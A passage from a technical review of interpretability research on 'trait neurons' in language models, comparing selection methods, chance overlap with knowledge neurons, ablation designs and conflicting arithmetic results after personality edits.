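| Average | 9.43 | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.61 |

NPTI did best on neuroticism, where it beat fine-tuning by half a point. It did worst on openness, although the adjectives "open" and "closed" had almost no effect. Two other methods that edit activations scored lower on average. ActAdd, which adds a steering vector at one layer, scored 8.20, and PAS, which adjusts attention heads, scored 6.93.

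Human judges also ranked NPTI's answers highly, but its lead over a good prompt is doubtful. In the study by Deng and colleagues, NPTI's average rank among five methods was 2.27, against 2.32 for the full-description prompt (lower is better). In *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), five people ranked four methods and placed the full-description prompt ahead of NPTI, with average ranks of 2.42 and 2.62.

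The effect on traits carries over to other models and questions. Deng and colleagues report average scores of 9.47 on Qwen2.5-7B, 9.15 on Gemma-2-9B and 8.22 on Mistral-7B. Wei and colleagues measured 9.83 on the newer Qwen3-8B and 9.55 on Gemma-3-12B. They also wrote a second test, SPBench, with 90 questions per trait covering 30 topics. On SPBench, NPTI scored 9.09 with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and the full-description prompt scored 9.10.

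Deng and colleagues then varied the settings to see what they cost in fluency, which ChatGPT rated on the same ten-point scale:

- Raising γ strengthened the trait but made the answers less fluent, in both the high-trait and low-trait directions.
- Lowering the 10-point threshold, which adds more neurons, had the same two effects.
- Removing the weight f barely changed the trait scores but lowered fluency for most traits.

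Deng and colleagues suggest that neurons with small differences may have little to do with the trait but strongly affect other things, such as fluency. The result for f fits this explanation and is early evidence that NPTI's selection includes neurons with other functions. It isn't conclusive, because removing f also strengthens the whole edit. Without f, a neuron that just passes the threshold would rise by 1.4 times a₉₅ instead of 0.53 times. The trait scores were already close to the maximum, so the stronger edit couldn't have raised them much.

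Deng and colleagues set γ to the value that gave the highest trait score while keeping fluency about level with prompting. They set the threshold at the point where fluency stopped improving much. With these settings, NPTI's average fluency was 9.86, compared with 9.94 for the one-adjective prompt, 9.92 for the full description and 9.84 for fine-tuning. They did not take knowledge or arithmetic into account when choosing either value. The fluency score measured only how naturally an answer conveyed thoughts and emotions, so a smoothly written answer with a wrong sum could earn full marks.

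Deng and colleagues also edited single layers and groups of five neighbouring layers for agreeableness and neuroticism. Editing the middle layers had the most effect, but most of the neurons that NPTI selects are in deeper layers. So the number of trait neurons in a layer is a poor guide to how much that layer determines the personality. Many of the neurons in deeper layers may respond to consequences of the persona, such as its choice of words, without doing much to produce the persona.

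### The same rule on different topics

If NPTI's rule finds neurons for the trait itself, it should select mostly the same neurons whatever the questions are about. Wei and colleagues tested this by sorting the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics, such as fashion, dating and education, and applying the 10-point rule to each topic separately. For each topic, they listed the activation probabilities of the selected neurons, with zeros for all the others. They then compared the topics using principal component analysis, which summarises long lists of numbers in a few dimensions.

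Within a single trait, the two most distant topics were about as far apart as different traits were from each other. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of the topic, because Wei and colleagues used the most distant of the 435 pairs among 30 topics. Still, the variation was not just noise, because related topics lay close together. The activation probabilities also reflect subject matter directly. For example, a neuron that responds to clothing words would be more active in every answer about fashion, whatever the persona. But if such a neuron passes the 10-point threshold on fashion questions, NPTI will class it as a trait neuron there, so the label depends partly on the questions.

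Wei and colleagues turned this into an editing method, IRIS, which gives more weight to neurons from topics similar to the current question. Taking the topic into account seems to help, but not for every trait. With the same γ, IRIS scored 9.59 on PersonalityBench and 9.26 on SPBench, compared with 9.43 and 9.09 for NPTI. The gain on PersonalityBench came mostly from openness, which rose from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell slightly.

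### How well a neuron sorts sentences

Average precision measures how well a neuron works as a classifier. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, sorted sentences by a neuron's activation and checked whether those about a given concept came first. The precision at each sentence about the concept is the share of sentences up to and including that one that are about the concept, and the score is the average of these precisions. If there are three such sentences and they come first, second and fourth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. A perfect sort scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of all the sentences that are about the concept.

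For each concept, Suau and colleagues had 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and 100 to 1,000 that didn't. In the model RoBERTa-Large, most concepts had at least one unit with an average precision above 0.90 when the comparison sentences didn't contain the keyword. Scores were often much lower when those sentences used the same word in a different sense. Many of the high-scoring units may therefore detect a word rather than its meaning, and the score can reveal this only if the comparison sentences also contain the word.

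Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to look for neurons tied to personality traits, with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as their main model. They asked the model to name the trait behind each of the 60 statements in the BFI-2 questionnaire and recorded the neurons' values at the last token of the prompt. For each trait, they treated its twelve statements as positive examples and the other 48 as negative, so a random ordering of the statements would score about 0.2.

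An "extraversion neuron" means something different in this study than in NPTI. BFI-2 contains statements for both ends of each trait, so a statement about being quiet counts as extraversion, as does one about being outgoing. A neuron with a high score responds to statements about extraversion, but it may not distinguish an extravert from an introvert, which is what NPTI is designed to find. Some of these neurons may also just help to produce the trait's name, since the model is about to write it at that token.

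The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait were mostly in the middle of the network, especially around layers 6–11 and 16–19 of 32. To measure overlap between traits, Harada and Hamada took the top 10% of neurons for each trait and, for each pair of traits, divided the number of neurons in both groups by the number in either. Two random groups of that size would share about 1% of all neurons and cover about 19% between them, giving a ratio of about 0.05. The ratio was far lower for every pair of traits.

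The scoring method favours finding separate neurons, so this result is weaker evidence for them than it looks. The positive statements for one trait are negative statements for the other four, so a neuron that responds to two traits can't score well on either. If all 24 statements about extraversion and agreeableness were at the top of a neuron's ranking, alternating between the two traits, its average precision would be only 0.5 to 0.6 for each. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their procedure doesn't search for neurons that respond to several traits. It can't detect neurons that also carry facts either, because all 60 statements are about personality.

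### Internal readouts and generated answers

Harada and Hamada next tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it were about another. They raised the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about that trait, and lowered the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements. They judged the result by the model's own answer and by a probe, a linear classifier trained to identify the trait from the residual stream.

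The edits targeted the top 30% of neurons in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. Raising the intended trait's neurons while lowering the original trait's changed the probe's prediction to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and rarely changed it to a third trait. Lowering only the original trait's neurons changed the prediction to the intended trait about a quarter as often as to other traits.

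The model's answers changed less, even though Harada and Hamada now chose about 138,000 neurons, the top 30% across the entire model. The success rate was roughly 50% at best. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. When the target was agreeableness or neuroticism, the model often answered "extraversion" instead, and edits for conscientiousness and openness had small effects. Editing layer 16 alone, which had worked well on the probe, almost never produced the intended answer.

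The probe reads the residual stream directly, but the model's answer also depends on later layers and on the attention heads, which the edit doesn't change. A shift in the probe's output alone therefore doesn't show that the model will behave differently.

In this experiment, at most 48 statements can switch to any one trait, and the test counts only those classified correctly before the edit. Naming a trait is also different from displaying it. The main limitation is that editing 30% of the neurons is not very selective. There will always be a top 30%, even if none of those neurons sorts the statements well, so only a comparison with a random 30% would show how much the selection matters. By contrast, Suau and colleagues needed only 50 of 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large to fill a text with references to football.

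### How far apart the averages are

Zheng and colleagues selected neurons by effect size, which compares a neuron's average activation for the two personas with its normal variation:

d = (mean for the high-trait persona − mean for the low-trait persona) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two variances. For each trait, they paired the first 1,000 questions from PersonalityBench with high-trait and low-trait descriptions. They recorded each neuron's value at the last token of the prompt, after the gate and the input were multiplied. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so d measures the response to reading about a persona, whereas NPTI measures neuron activity as the model writes in character.

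Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large, but effects of this size are common in these models. The table shows the share of neurons with an effect size above 0.8, in either direction, in layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to Zheng and colleagues, each is the first layer in its model where the personas separate clearly.

| Trait | LLaMA, layer 12 | Qwen, layer 14 |
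|---|---|---|
| Openness | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Neuroticism | 29.2% | 36.4% |
| Extraversion | 28.8% | 42.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Agreeableness | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| Average | 28.9% | 39.8% |

The LLaMA percentages add up to more than 100%, so some neurons must pass the threshold for more than one trait. The five groups have 20,675 places between them, but the layer has only 14,336 neurons. Even if every neuron passed for at least one trait, 6,339 places would be left over. Each neuron can fill at most four of these, so at least 1,585 neurons pass for two or more traits, and the true number is probably much higher. Harada and Hamada, by contrast, found separate groups in the same model. The two studies used different texts, but the measure matters too. Here each trait has its own comparison, so passing for one trait doesn't count against a neuron for another.

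Even with a large effect size, the activations for the two personas overlap a lot. This happens, for example, if both sets of activations follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means 0.8 standard deviations apart.

1. The two curves cross halfway, 0.4 standard deviations from each mean.
2. In a normal distribution, 34.5% of values lie more than 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and 34.5% lie more than 0.4 below it.
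3. So 34.5% of the low-trait values lie above the crossing point, and 34.5% of the high-trait values lie below it.
4. These two tails make up the area that the curves share, which is 69%.

Guessing the persona from this neuron's activation alone would be right 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figures are only a guide, because real activations may not follow a normal distribution.

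With 1,000 prompts for each persona, chance can't explain so many large effects, but they may have simpler causes than personality. The prompts draw on only 80 descriptions for each end of a trait, so a neuron could pass by responding to words that recur in them. Every prompt also ends with the same few characters. If that keeps a neuron's activation nearly constant, even a tiny shift in its average will produce a large d. Partly for this reason, the DPN-LE method of Zheng and colleagues also requires the raw difference between the averages to be large.

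Zheng and colleagues lowered the effect-size threshold to 0.3 for Qwen because its activation differences were generally weaker, yet a larger share of its neurons exceeded 0.8. Both can be true if Qwen's activations also vary less, because effect size measures the difference relative to that variation.

### What the label "trait neuron" means

| Measure | Texts compared | When the neuron is recorded | Selection |
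|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | answers in two opposite personas | at every generated token | difference above 10 points |
| Average precision | statements about one trait and about the other four | at the last token of the prompt | highest-scoring neurons, up to the top 30% |
| Effect size | prompts with two opposite personas | at the last token of the prompt | \|d\| above 0.8, plus a large raw difference |

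Activation probability and effect size compare a neuron's activation between two personas, and average precision compares it between statements about different traits. In every case, the selection uses only texts about personality. A neuron that is active at 45% of tokens in extraverted answers and 30% in introverted ones might also be active at 60% of tokens in an arithmetic solution, and NPTI would still class it as an extraversion neuron. Zheng and colleagues write that their selection leaves out neurons "involved in general language processing", but a comparison between two personas can't establish this.

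The difference in activity may not come from the trait itself, as with the neuron for medical terms that is more active in anxious writing. In Deng and colleagues' printed examples, the extraverted answer is full of exclamation marks, so a neuron that responds to exclamation marks could pass the threshold for extraversion. Raising that neuron's activation might even improve the trait score, if the judge scores livelier text as more extraverted.

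The high trait scores show that changing thousands of selected neurons together changes the personality, but not that each neuron contributes. Some may have no effect on the trait. A "trait neuron" is only a neuron whose activation differs between two personas, and it may well have other functions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to record its activation on unrelated text, or change it and measure something other than the trait.

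## How can a neuron be shown to do more than one job?

The strongest test of whether a neuron serves both personality and knowledge is to disable it and see whether both behaviours change more than they do when similar, randomly chosen neurons are disabled. Researchers can also select neurons for a personality trait and for knowledge separately, then check whether the two groups overlap more than they would by chance. Counting the learned features that a neuron is connected to measures how many things it represents, but not whether they affect the model's answers. Reading the texts that activate the neuron gives the weakest evidence.

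### Reading the texts that activate a neuron

Researchers usually read a neuron by running the model on a large collection of text and looking at the passages that activate it most. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, this method would have missed the secondary features. To find a second job, researchers should therefore sample passages from the neuron's whole range of activations, including negative ones.

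The reader must also work out what the passages have in common, which is easy to get wrong. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, by Ait Hou and Hwa, describes one feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting learned features, automatically labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa found that the feature was active on 47.5% of their inputs, far too many for such a narrow category. It also responded about equally to different meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick".

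Even an accurate description covers only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron affects, so reading is a good source of hypotheses but can't confirm them.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose researchers select one group of neurons using persona texts and another using factual questions, and then count the neurons in both groups. Two large groups will always share some neurons. If the model has N neurons and the groups contain T and K of them, each neuron in the first group has a K/N chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

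T × K / N.

Zheng and colleagues report that NPTI selects an average of 43,363 trait neurons out of the 458,752 in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. If another method labeled 5% of all neurons as knowledge neurons, then 5% of the trait neurons, or about 2,170, would be in both groups by chance alone. A paper could therefore truthfully report two thousand neurons shared by personality and knowledge even if the two were unrelated.

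With groups this large, the overlap produced by chance varies little, with a standard deviation of about 43 neurons. An overlap of 2,300 would be statistically significant even though it is only 6% above the chance average. The size of the excess is therefore more informative than its significance.

This calculation assumes that both groups are spread evenly through the model, which is unlikely. NPTI's trait neurons are mostly in the deeper layers, which Deng and colleagues relate to an earlier finding that the last few feed-forward layers are more important for conceptual knowledge. If both groups were confined to the same half of the layers, the expected overlap would double to about 4,340. If both methods also selected only from the more active half of the neurons in those layers, it would double again to about 8,670, or a fifth of the trait neurons, even if the two functions were unrelated.

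The effect of layers can be this large in practice. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train the chatbot to write better ones. They trained some to prefer helpful replies and others to prefer harmless ones. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation, then measured overlap as the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either.

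The overlap between the helpfulness and harmlessness neurons was about 50%. Two groups of 10% drawn at random from the whole model would have an overlap of about 5%. But when Tanwar and Atanasova drew random neurons in the same proportion from each layer as the real groups, the average overlap was 30%. More than half of the excess over 5% therefore came from the layers the neurons were in. Some neurons are highly active for almost any text, and selecting by average activation would put them in both groups, which may explain the substantial gap that remains between 30% and 50%.

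Overlap can vary between layers, which a single figure for the whole model would hide. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different subjects. In layer 5, nearly every pair of subjects had a high overlap. By layer 25, the overlap was high mainly for similar subjects, and by layer 35 it had risen again for similar and dissimilar subjects alike.

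### How researchers find knowledge neurons

An overlap test also needs a convincing way to select the knowledge neurons. The best-known method comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai and colleagues, 2022), which studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) sets out the calculation, which works as follows for the prompt "Paris is the capital of".

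1. Run the model and record the neuron's value, w̄.
2. Set the neuron to zero and raise it to w̄ in small steps. At each step, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "France" changes as the neuron's value rises.
3. Average these gradients and multiply the result by w̄.

With very small steps, the score is

w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0),

where P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value w. The score is therefore the probability that the model would lose if this one neuron were switched off. If "France" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.08. Neurons that score above a threshold count as knowledge neurons for that fact.

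Chen, Dejl and Toni adapted the method to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and to answers longer than one word. They turned each question into a multiple-choice question, so that the model only had to produce a letter, and shuffled the options to reduce the influence of the letters themselves. They used 552 school exam questions in six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages.

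Many neurons scored highly for unrelated questions. To correct for this, Chen, Dejl and Toni multiplied each score by log(C / (c + 1)), where C is the number of questions and c is the number for which the neuron scores highly. With 552 questions, the multiplier is about 4.5 for a neuron that scores highly on 5 of them and 1.4 for one that scores highly on 137. They also removed every neuron that appeared for more than 30% of the questions. The removed neurons mostly promoted option letters, punctuation and common words such as "and". About 13 neurons remained for each exam question.

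They then doubled these neurons' values or set them to zero, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table compares this change with the change for questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affected both kinds of question equally.

| Neurons | Exam questions, doubled | Exam questions, set to zero | Languages, doubled | Languages, set to zero |
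|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Chen, Dejl and Toni's method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

On exam questions, the adapted version of the original method found neurons that were no more relevant to the question than to unrelated questions. The corrections improved this a lot, but the neurons found with them don't control the answer by themselves. Doubling them changed whether the model was right on 12.6% of exam questions, and setting them to zero changed it on 18.2%.

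The neurons for any two school subjects overlapped by 35% to 49%, compared with 2% to 13% for any two languages. Chen, Dejl and Toni conclude that single neurons tend to store concepts from several subjects. They don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, but we can estimate it. With 13 neurons for each of 100 questions, a subject has at most about 1,300 of the model's 352,256 neurons. Two random groups of that size would share about five neurons, or less than 1%. Even if both groups were confined to the same five layers, they would share only about 30. Chance can't explain the overlap between subjects, but shared content might, since the overlap was highest for biology and geography, which have topics in common. A neuron that responds to the general phrasing of exam questions could also pass the filter if it appeared for fewer than 30% of the questions.

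An NPTI edit is broad compared with these small groups of neurons. Suppose a fact depends on 13 neurons scattered at random through LLaMA-3-8B. An edit to 43,363 neurons, or 9.45% of the model's total, would change at least one of them with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0945)¹³, or about 72%. Most such facts would therefore share a neuron with the trait by chance. To show a real link, a study would have to find that the edit changes clearly more than 1.2 of the 13 neurons, the average expected by chance.

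### Facts, word patterns or routing

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) object that these neurons hold patterns of words more than facts. They found that methods for editing facts could also change how a model handles some points of grammar. On this view, a neuron might raise the probability of "France" after "Paris is the capital of" because those words often occur together. Disturbing the neuron could then lower the model's score on one phrasing of a question without removing the fact.

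*Darkness Visible* (2026) objects instead that knowledge neurons direct the model's processing and store nothing. It applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts in a single layer of 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to a group of 27 that the paper had already identified as routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Berlin" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards function words, while the fact itself arrives through attention.

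Twenty prompts and one layer are a small sample. The 30% rule of Chen, Dejl and Toni would have removed all eight recurring neurons, so the objection applies mainly to knowledge neurons selected without such a filter. The method also scores neurons one at a time, and disabling twenty together can have an effect quite different from the sum of their separate effects.

An unfiltered list of knowledge neurons may consist largely of neurons that influence word choice in every kind of text. NPTI also tends to select frequently active neurons, so its personality neurons could overlap heavily with that list even if none of the shared neurons stores a fact. Editing the shared neurons might still lower scores on factual questions by making the model worse at producing the answers.

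### When shared words look like shared neurons

Any neuron that responds to an ambiguous word can end up in both groups, like the neuron for the word "mean". Ait Hou and Hwa measured the size of this effect by comparing four kinds of sentence pairs.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" for money in both sentences | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
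| **Different words** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

They used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have labelled the meaning of each word. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when two sentences shared only a word than when they shared only a meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap as a share of the full range:

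R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different).

R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2. Shared words therefore distort the comparison most in the early layers, where the model has done little to separate a word's meanings. When a standard measure flagged a neuron as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated it shared a word. The test sentences were chosen for their ambiguous words, so the figure would presumably be lower for ordinary text.

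Ait Hou and Hwa then disabled neurons to see which ones mattered for meaning. They called a neuron sense-selective if its activation differed strongly between two meanings of a word (an effect size above 2), and sense-blind if it barely differed (below 0.5). For 53 words, they disabled 142 GPT-2 neurons in each group by replacing their activations with their averages. The table shows how perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, changed on sentences with each meaning. An increase means that disabling the neurons made the model's predictions worse.

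| Disabled neurons | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The sense-blind neurons are active for both meanings, so an overlap count would include them, but disabling them had little effect on either meaning. The neurons selective for meaning B clearly matter for that meaning. The evidence for meaning A is weaker, because disabling random neurons changed perplexity by a larger amount in the opposite direction. The paper reports that disabling selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as disabling sense-blind ones. The same calculation gives about 5 when the comparison is with random neurons.

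A study of the overlap between personality and knowledge could deal with this problem by removing the words that its two sets of texts share and checking whether the overlap remains.

### Counting the features connected to a neuron

Overlap tests find only the functions researchers thought to look for. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count a neuron's functions without choosing them in advance. They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, for which Neuronpedia provides autoencoders with 32,768 features. They treated a feature as connected to a neuron if the weight between them was above 0.2.

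Some features are near-duplicates, such as separate features for different breeds of dog, so simply counting a neuron's features would exaggerate how polysemantic it is. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each feature. They grouped features with similar descriptions and defined a neuron's polysemanticity as the number of groups it was connected to. More than a third of the strongly connected neurons were connected to only one or two groups, while a few "super-neurons" were connected to more than 500.

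This measure depends on accurate features and accurate descriptions of them. The GPT-2 feature with the misleading label shows how a description can fail. The features can also fail, since Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the features active for ambiguous words did not distinguish between two meanings. The neurons that Gong and colleagues counted are the coordinates of a layer's activation vector, which may not be the hidden units that NPTI edits.

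For studying personality, knowing which features a neuron connects to is more useful than knowing how many. A neuron with forty connections may have none related to personality. Researchers would need to find neurons strongly connected to both a trait feature and a knowledge feature, then change those neurons to see whether both connections matter.

### Disabling neurons and testing both behaviours

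Disabling a neuron tests whether the model uses it. Researchers set its activation to zero or to its average value and measure both behaviours. If both get worse, the neuron may contribute to both, or the change may have damaged the model as a whole.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disabled a core set of parameters in language models and tested how well the models could still predict brain activity. The predictions got worse, but perplexity also rose so sharply that general damage might have been the cause. A comparison with disabling random parameters made this less likely but didn't rule it out. The paper recommends disabling different proportions of the parameters to see how the effect grows. It also recommends a comparison with disabling a different set of parameters whose loss does equal damage to the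 model's general ability to predict text.

Opposite effects on two behaviours can also mislead. When Tanwar and Atanasova disabled the top neurons of the harmlessness models, average accuracy fell by 12 points on safety tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. Disabling the top neurons of the helpfulness models had the reverse effect. They conclude that each group of neurons supports its own objective and hinders the other.

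A simpler explanation for the detailed results is that the reward models became less sure of their preferences. That would move their accuracy towards 50%, the score expected from random guessing between two replies. When the harmlessness models had to prefer a refusal to an offensive reply, their accuracy fell from 99% to about 72%. When they had to prefer an answer to a needless refusal, it rose from about 6% to 33%. Most of the other two-way tests show the same pattern. These results show that the neurons matter to the model's preferences, but they are poor evidence that the neurons actively oppose the other objective.

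A consistent effect across tasks can also have more than one explanation. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that changing neurons common to four tasks had consistent effects on all four. The tasks may rely on the same skill, or the neurons may be needed for almost any text.

### Neurons for safety and helpfulness

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined selection, comparison and intervention in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, and theirs is the best available design for studying personality. They studied Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about seven billion parameters, to find out why training a chatbot to be harmless often makes it less helpful.

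1. **Training.** They fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations. They then trained one copy to prefer harmless replies and another to prefer helpful ones. The training method only multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor. The neurons' weight vectors stay the same, so a given neuron means the same thing in every copy.
2. **Selection.** They ran a copy and the model it came from on the same text, and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between the two (the root mean square difference over all generated tokens). They took the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in the harmless copy as safety neurons, and found helpfulness neurons in the same way.
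3. **Comparison.** They correlated the neuron rankings from seven training sets, which covered safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction.
4. **Patching.** While one copy wrote a reply, they replaced the activations of the shared neurons with those of the other copy at every token. They then scored the reply for both safety and helpfulness.

Further results supported the selection of safety neurons. These neurons made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Patching their activations from the harmless copy into the original model gave it over 90% of the copy's safety performance. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. When Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

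Safety and helpfulness shared about 15,000 neurons. If each list contained 20,000 neurons, only about 1,140 would overlap by chance in Llama 2. The table shows what happened when Chen, Wang and colleagues patched the shared neurons. A separate model scored the replies for harm, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Harmless copy with helpful activations: harm | Same: helpfulness | Helpful copy with harmless activations: harm | Same: helpfulness |
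|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Patching made the harmless copies more helpful and less safe, and the helpful copies safer and less helpful. These are large changes. Safety training had lowered Llama 2's harm score by 9.4 points on the same benchmark, so the 9.7-point increase from patching cancels the entire benefit. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict because they require different activations from the same neurons.

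The patching results show that the shared neurons, taken together, affect both scores. The results are less convincing about why the two goals conflict. The shared neurons make up about three quarters of each list, so patching them copies most of the difference between the two models, and the table has no comparison with unshared or random neurons. The questions also came from BeaverTails, a benchmark of prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. A more helpful answer to such a prompt is often more harmful, so some of the conflict comes from the choice of questions.

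The finding closest to our subject is that the neurons for reasoning are "distinct" from those for safety and helpfulness. The evidence for this is weaker, because it consists only of low correlations between the neuron rankings. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not patch the reasoning neurons, and these correlations don't show how many of the top neurons are shared. One of their two reasoning sets had only 984 examples, compared with more than 40,000 in each of the main safety and helpfulness sets. They attribute an odd result for Gemma to a similarly small training set.

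In the same study, the reading test might have revealed little about the safety neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues looked up the words that the top safety neurons promote most strongly and found patterns such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

### Comparing shared and unshared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova made part of the missing comparison. They trained more reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness together, then disabled the neurons shared by the two objectives and, separately, those selected for only one. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

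| Disabled neurons | Safety tasks (baseline 61.0%) | Helpfulness tasks (baseline 50.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly mattered most. Group size may explain part of the difference, because with two lists of equal length and an overlap of 50%, the shared group is twice as large as either of the others. The shared neurons also have high average activations in both kinds of model, so setting them to zero is a bigger change. Neither point obviously accounts for an effect more than eight times as large on safety tasks, but comparing groups matched for size and activation would have settled the question.

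Tanwar and Atanasova also patched activations from each single-objective model into the combined one. They scored each task +1 if the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. For the shared neurons, the average on safety tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This supports the idea that the two objectives affect the same neurons differently. On helpfulness tasks the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, a difference too small to mean much.

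### Applying the design to personality and knowledge

No published study seems to apply this design to a personality trait and factual knowledge, although one may exist. Zheng and colleagues base their claim of a link on the capability losses and on plots of activations from persona prompts. High-trait and low-trait prompts form separate clusters in these plots, and they describe the neurons "in the intersectional areas" as serving both personality and knowledge. But the plots can't show whether any neuron does both jobs, because each point is a prompt rather than a neuron and none of the prompts tests knowledge. They suggest that future work find the neurons most closely related to reasoning and leave them out of the edit, which would require the missing measurements.

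The safety study finds neurons by comparing a model before and after a short period of training. A model learns most of its facts earlier, during its original training, so the study can't simply be repeated with facts in place of helpfulness. It may be better to use Chen, Dejl and Toni's method to find both knowledge and personality neurons. Researchers could put factual questions and personality items in the same multiple-choice format, then score each neuron by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer or of the answer that shows a trait such as introversion. Questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves, so researchers would also have to confirm that the personality neurons change its open-ended replies.

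Researchers could then disable four groups of neurons: shared, trait-only, knowledge-only and random. The groups should be equal in size and matched for layer and typical activation. Researchers would disable different proportions of each group and measure the trait, factual recall, arithmetic and fluency each time. If the shared neurons serve both functions, disabling them should change the trait and lower factual recall clearly more than disabling random neurons does. If disabling the trait-only neurons lowers recall just as much, sharing would be a poor explanation for the loss.

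## What happens to knowledge and reasoning when trait neurons are edited?

Two teams have measured how NPTI edits affect the general capability of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and their results conflict. Deng and colleagues, who developed NPTI, found that arithmetic accuracy changed by +0.3 to −4.1 points, depending on the trait. Zheng and colleagues re-ran the method with the same edit strength (γ = 1.4) and found losses of 5.2 to 66.0 points. In the re-run, factual recall fell much less than arithmetic. No published work seems to explain the conflict, although the results are more alike than their sizes suggest.

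### Arithmetic scores in the two studies

GSM8K is the only test that both teams used. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the unedited model, which scored 77.9% in the original study and 75.36% in the re-run.

| Trait | Deng and colleagues, high-trait | Deng and colleagues, low-trait | Zheng and colleagues, high-trait | Zheng and colleagues, low-trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
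| Agreeableness | −1.1 | −3.2 | −15.1 | −33.2 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −29.3 |
| Extraversion | −1.2 | −3.4 | −14.6 | −60.3 |
| Neuroticism | −2.4 | −0.5 | −27.6 | −15.1 |
| Openness | −0.8 | −4.1 | −17.6 | −66.0 |
| Average | −1.0 | −2.6 | −16.0 | −40.8 |

Across all ten edits, the average loss in the re-run is about 15 times the original figure. In the re-run, the low-openness edit reduced the number of correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions from 994 to 123.

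Chance could explain several of the original losses individually, since a score near 78% on 1,319 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points. But the edits rank in nearly the same order in both studies, and the correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.93. In both, low openness is the most harmful edit, followed by low extraversion and low agreeableness, and high conscientiousness is the least harmful.

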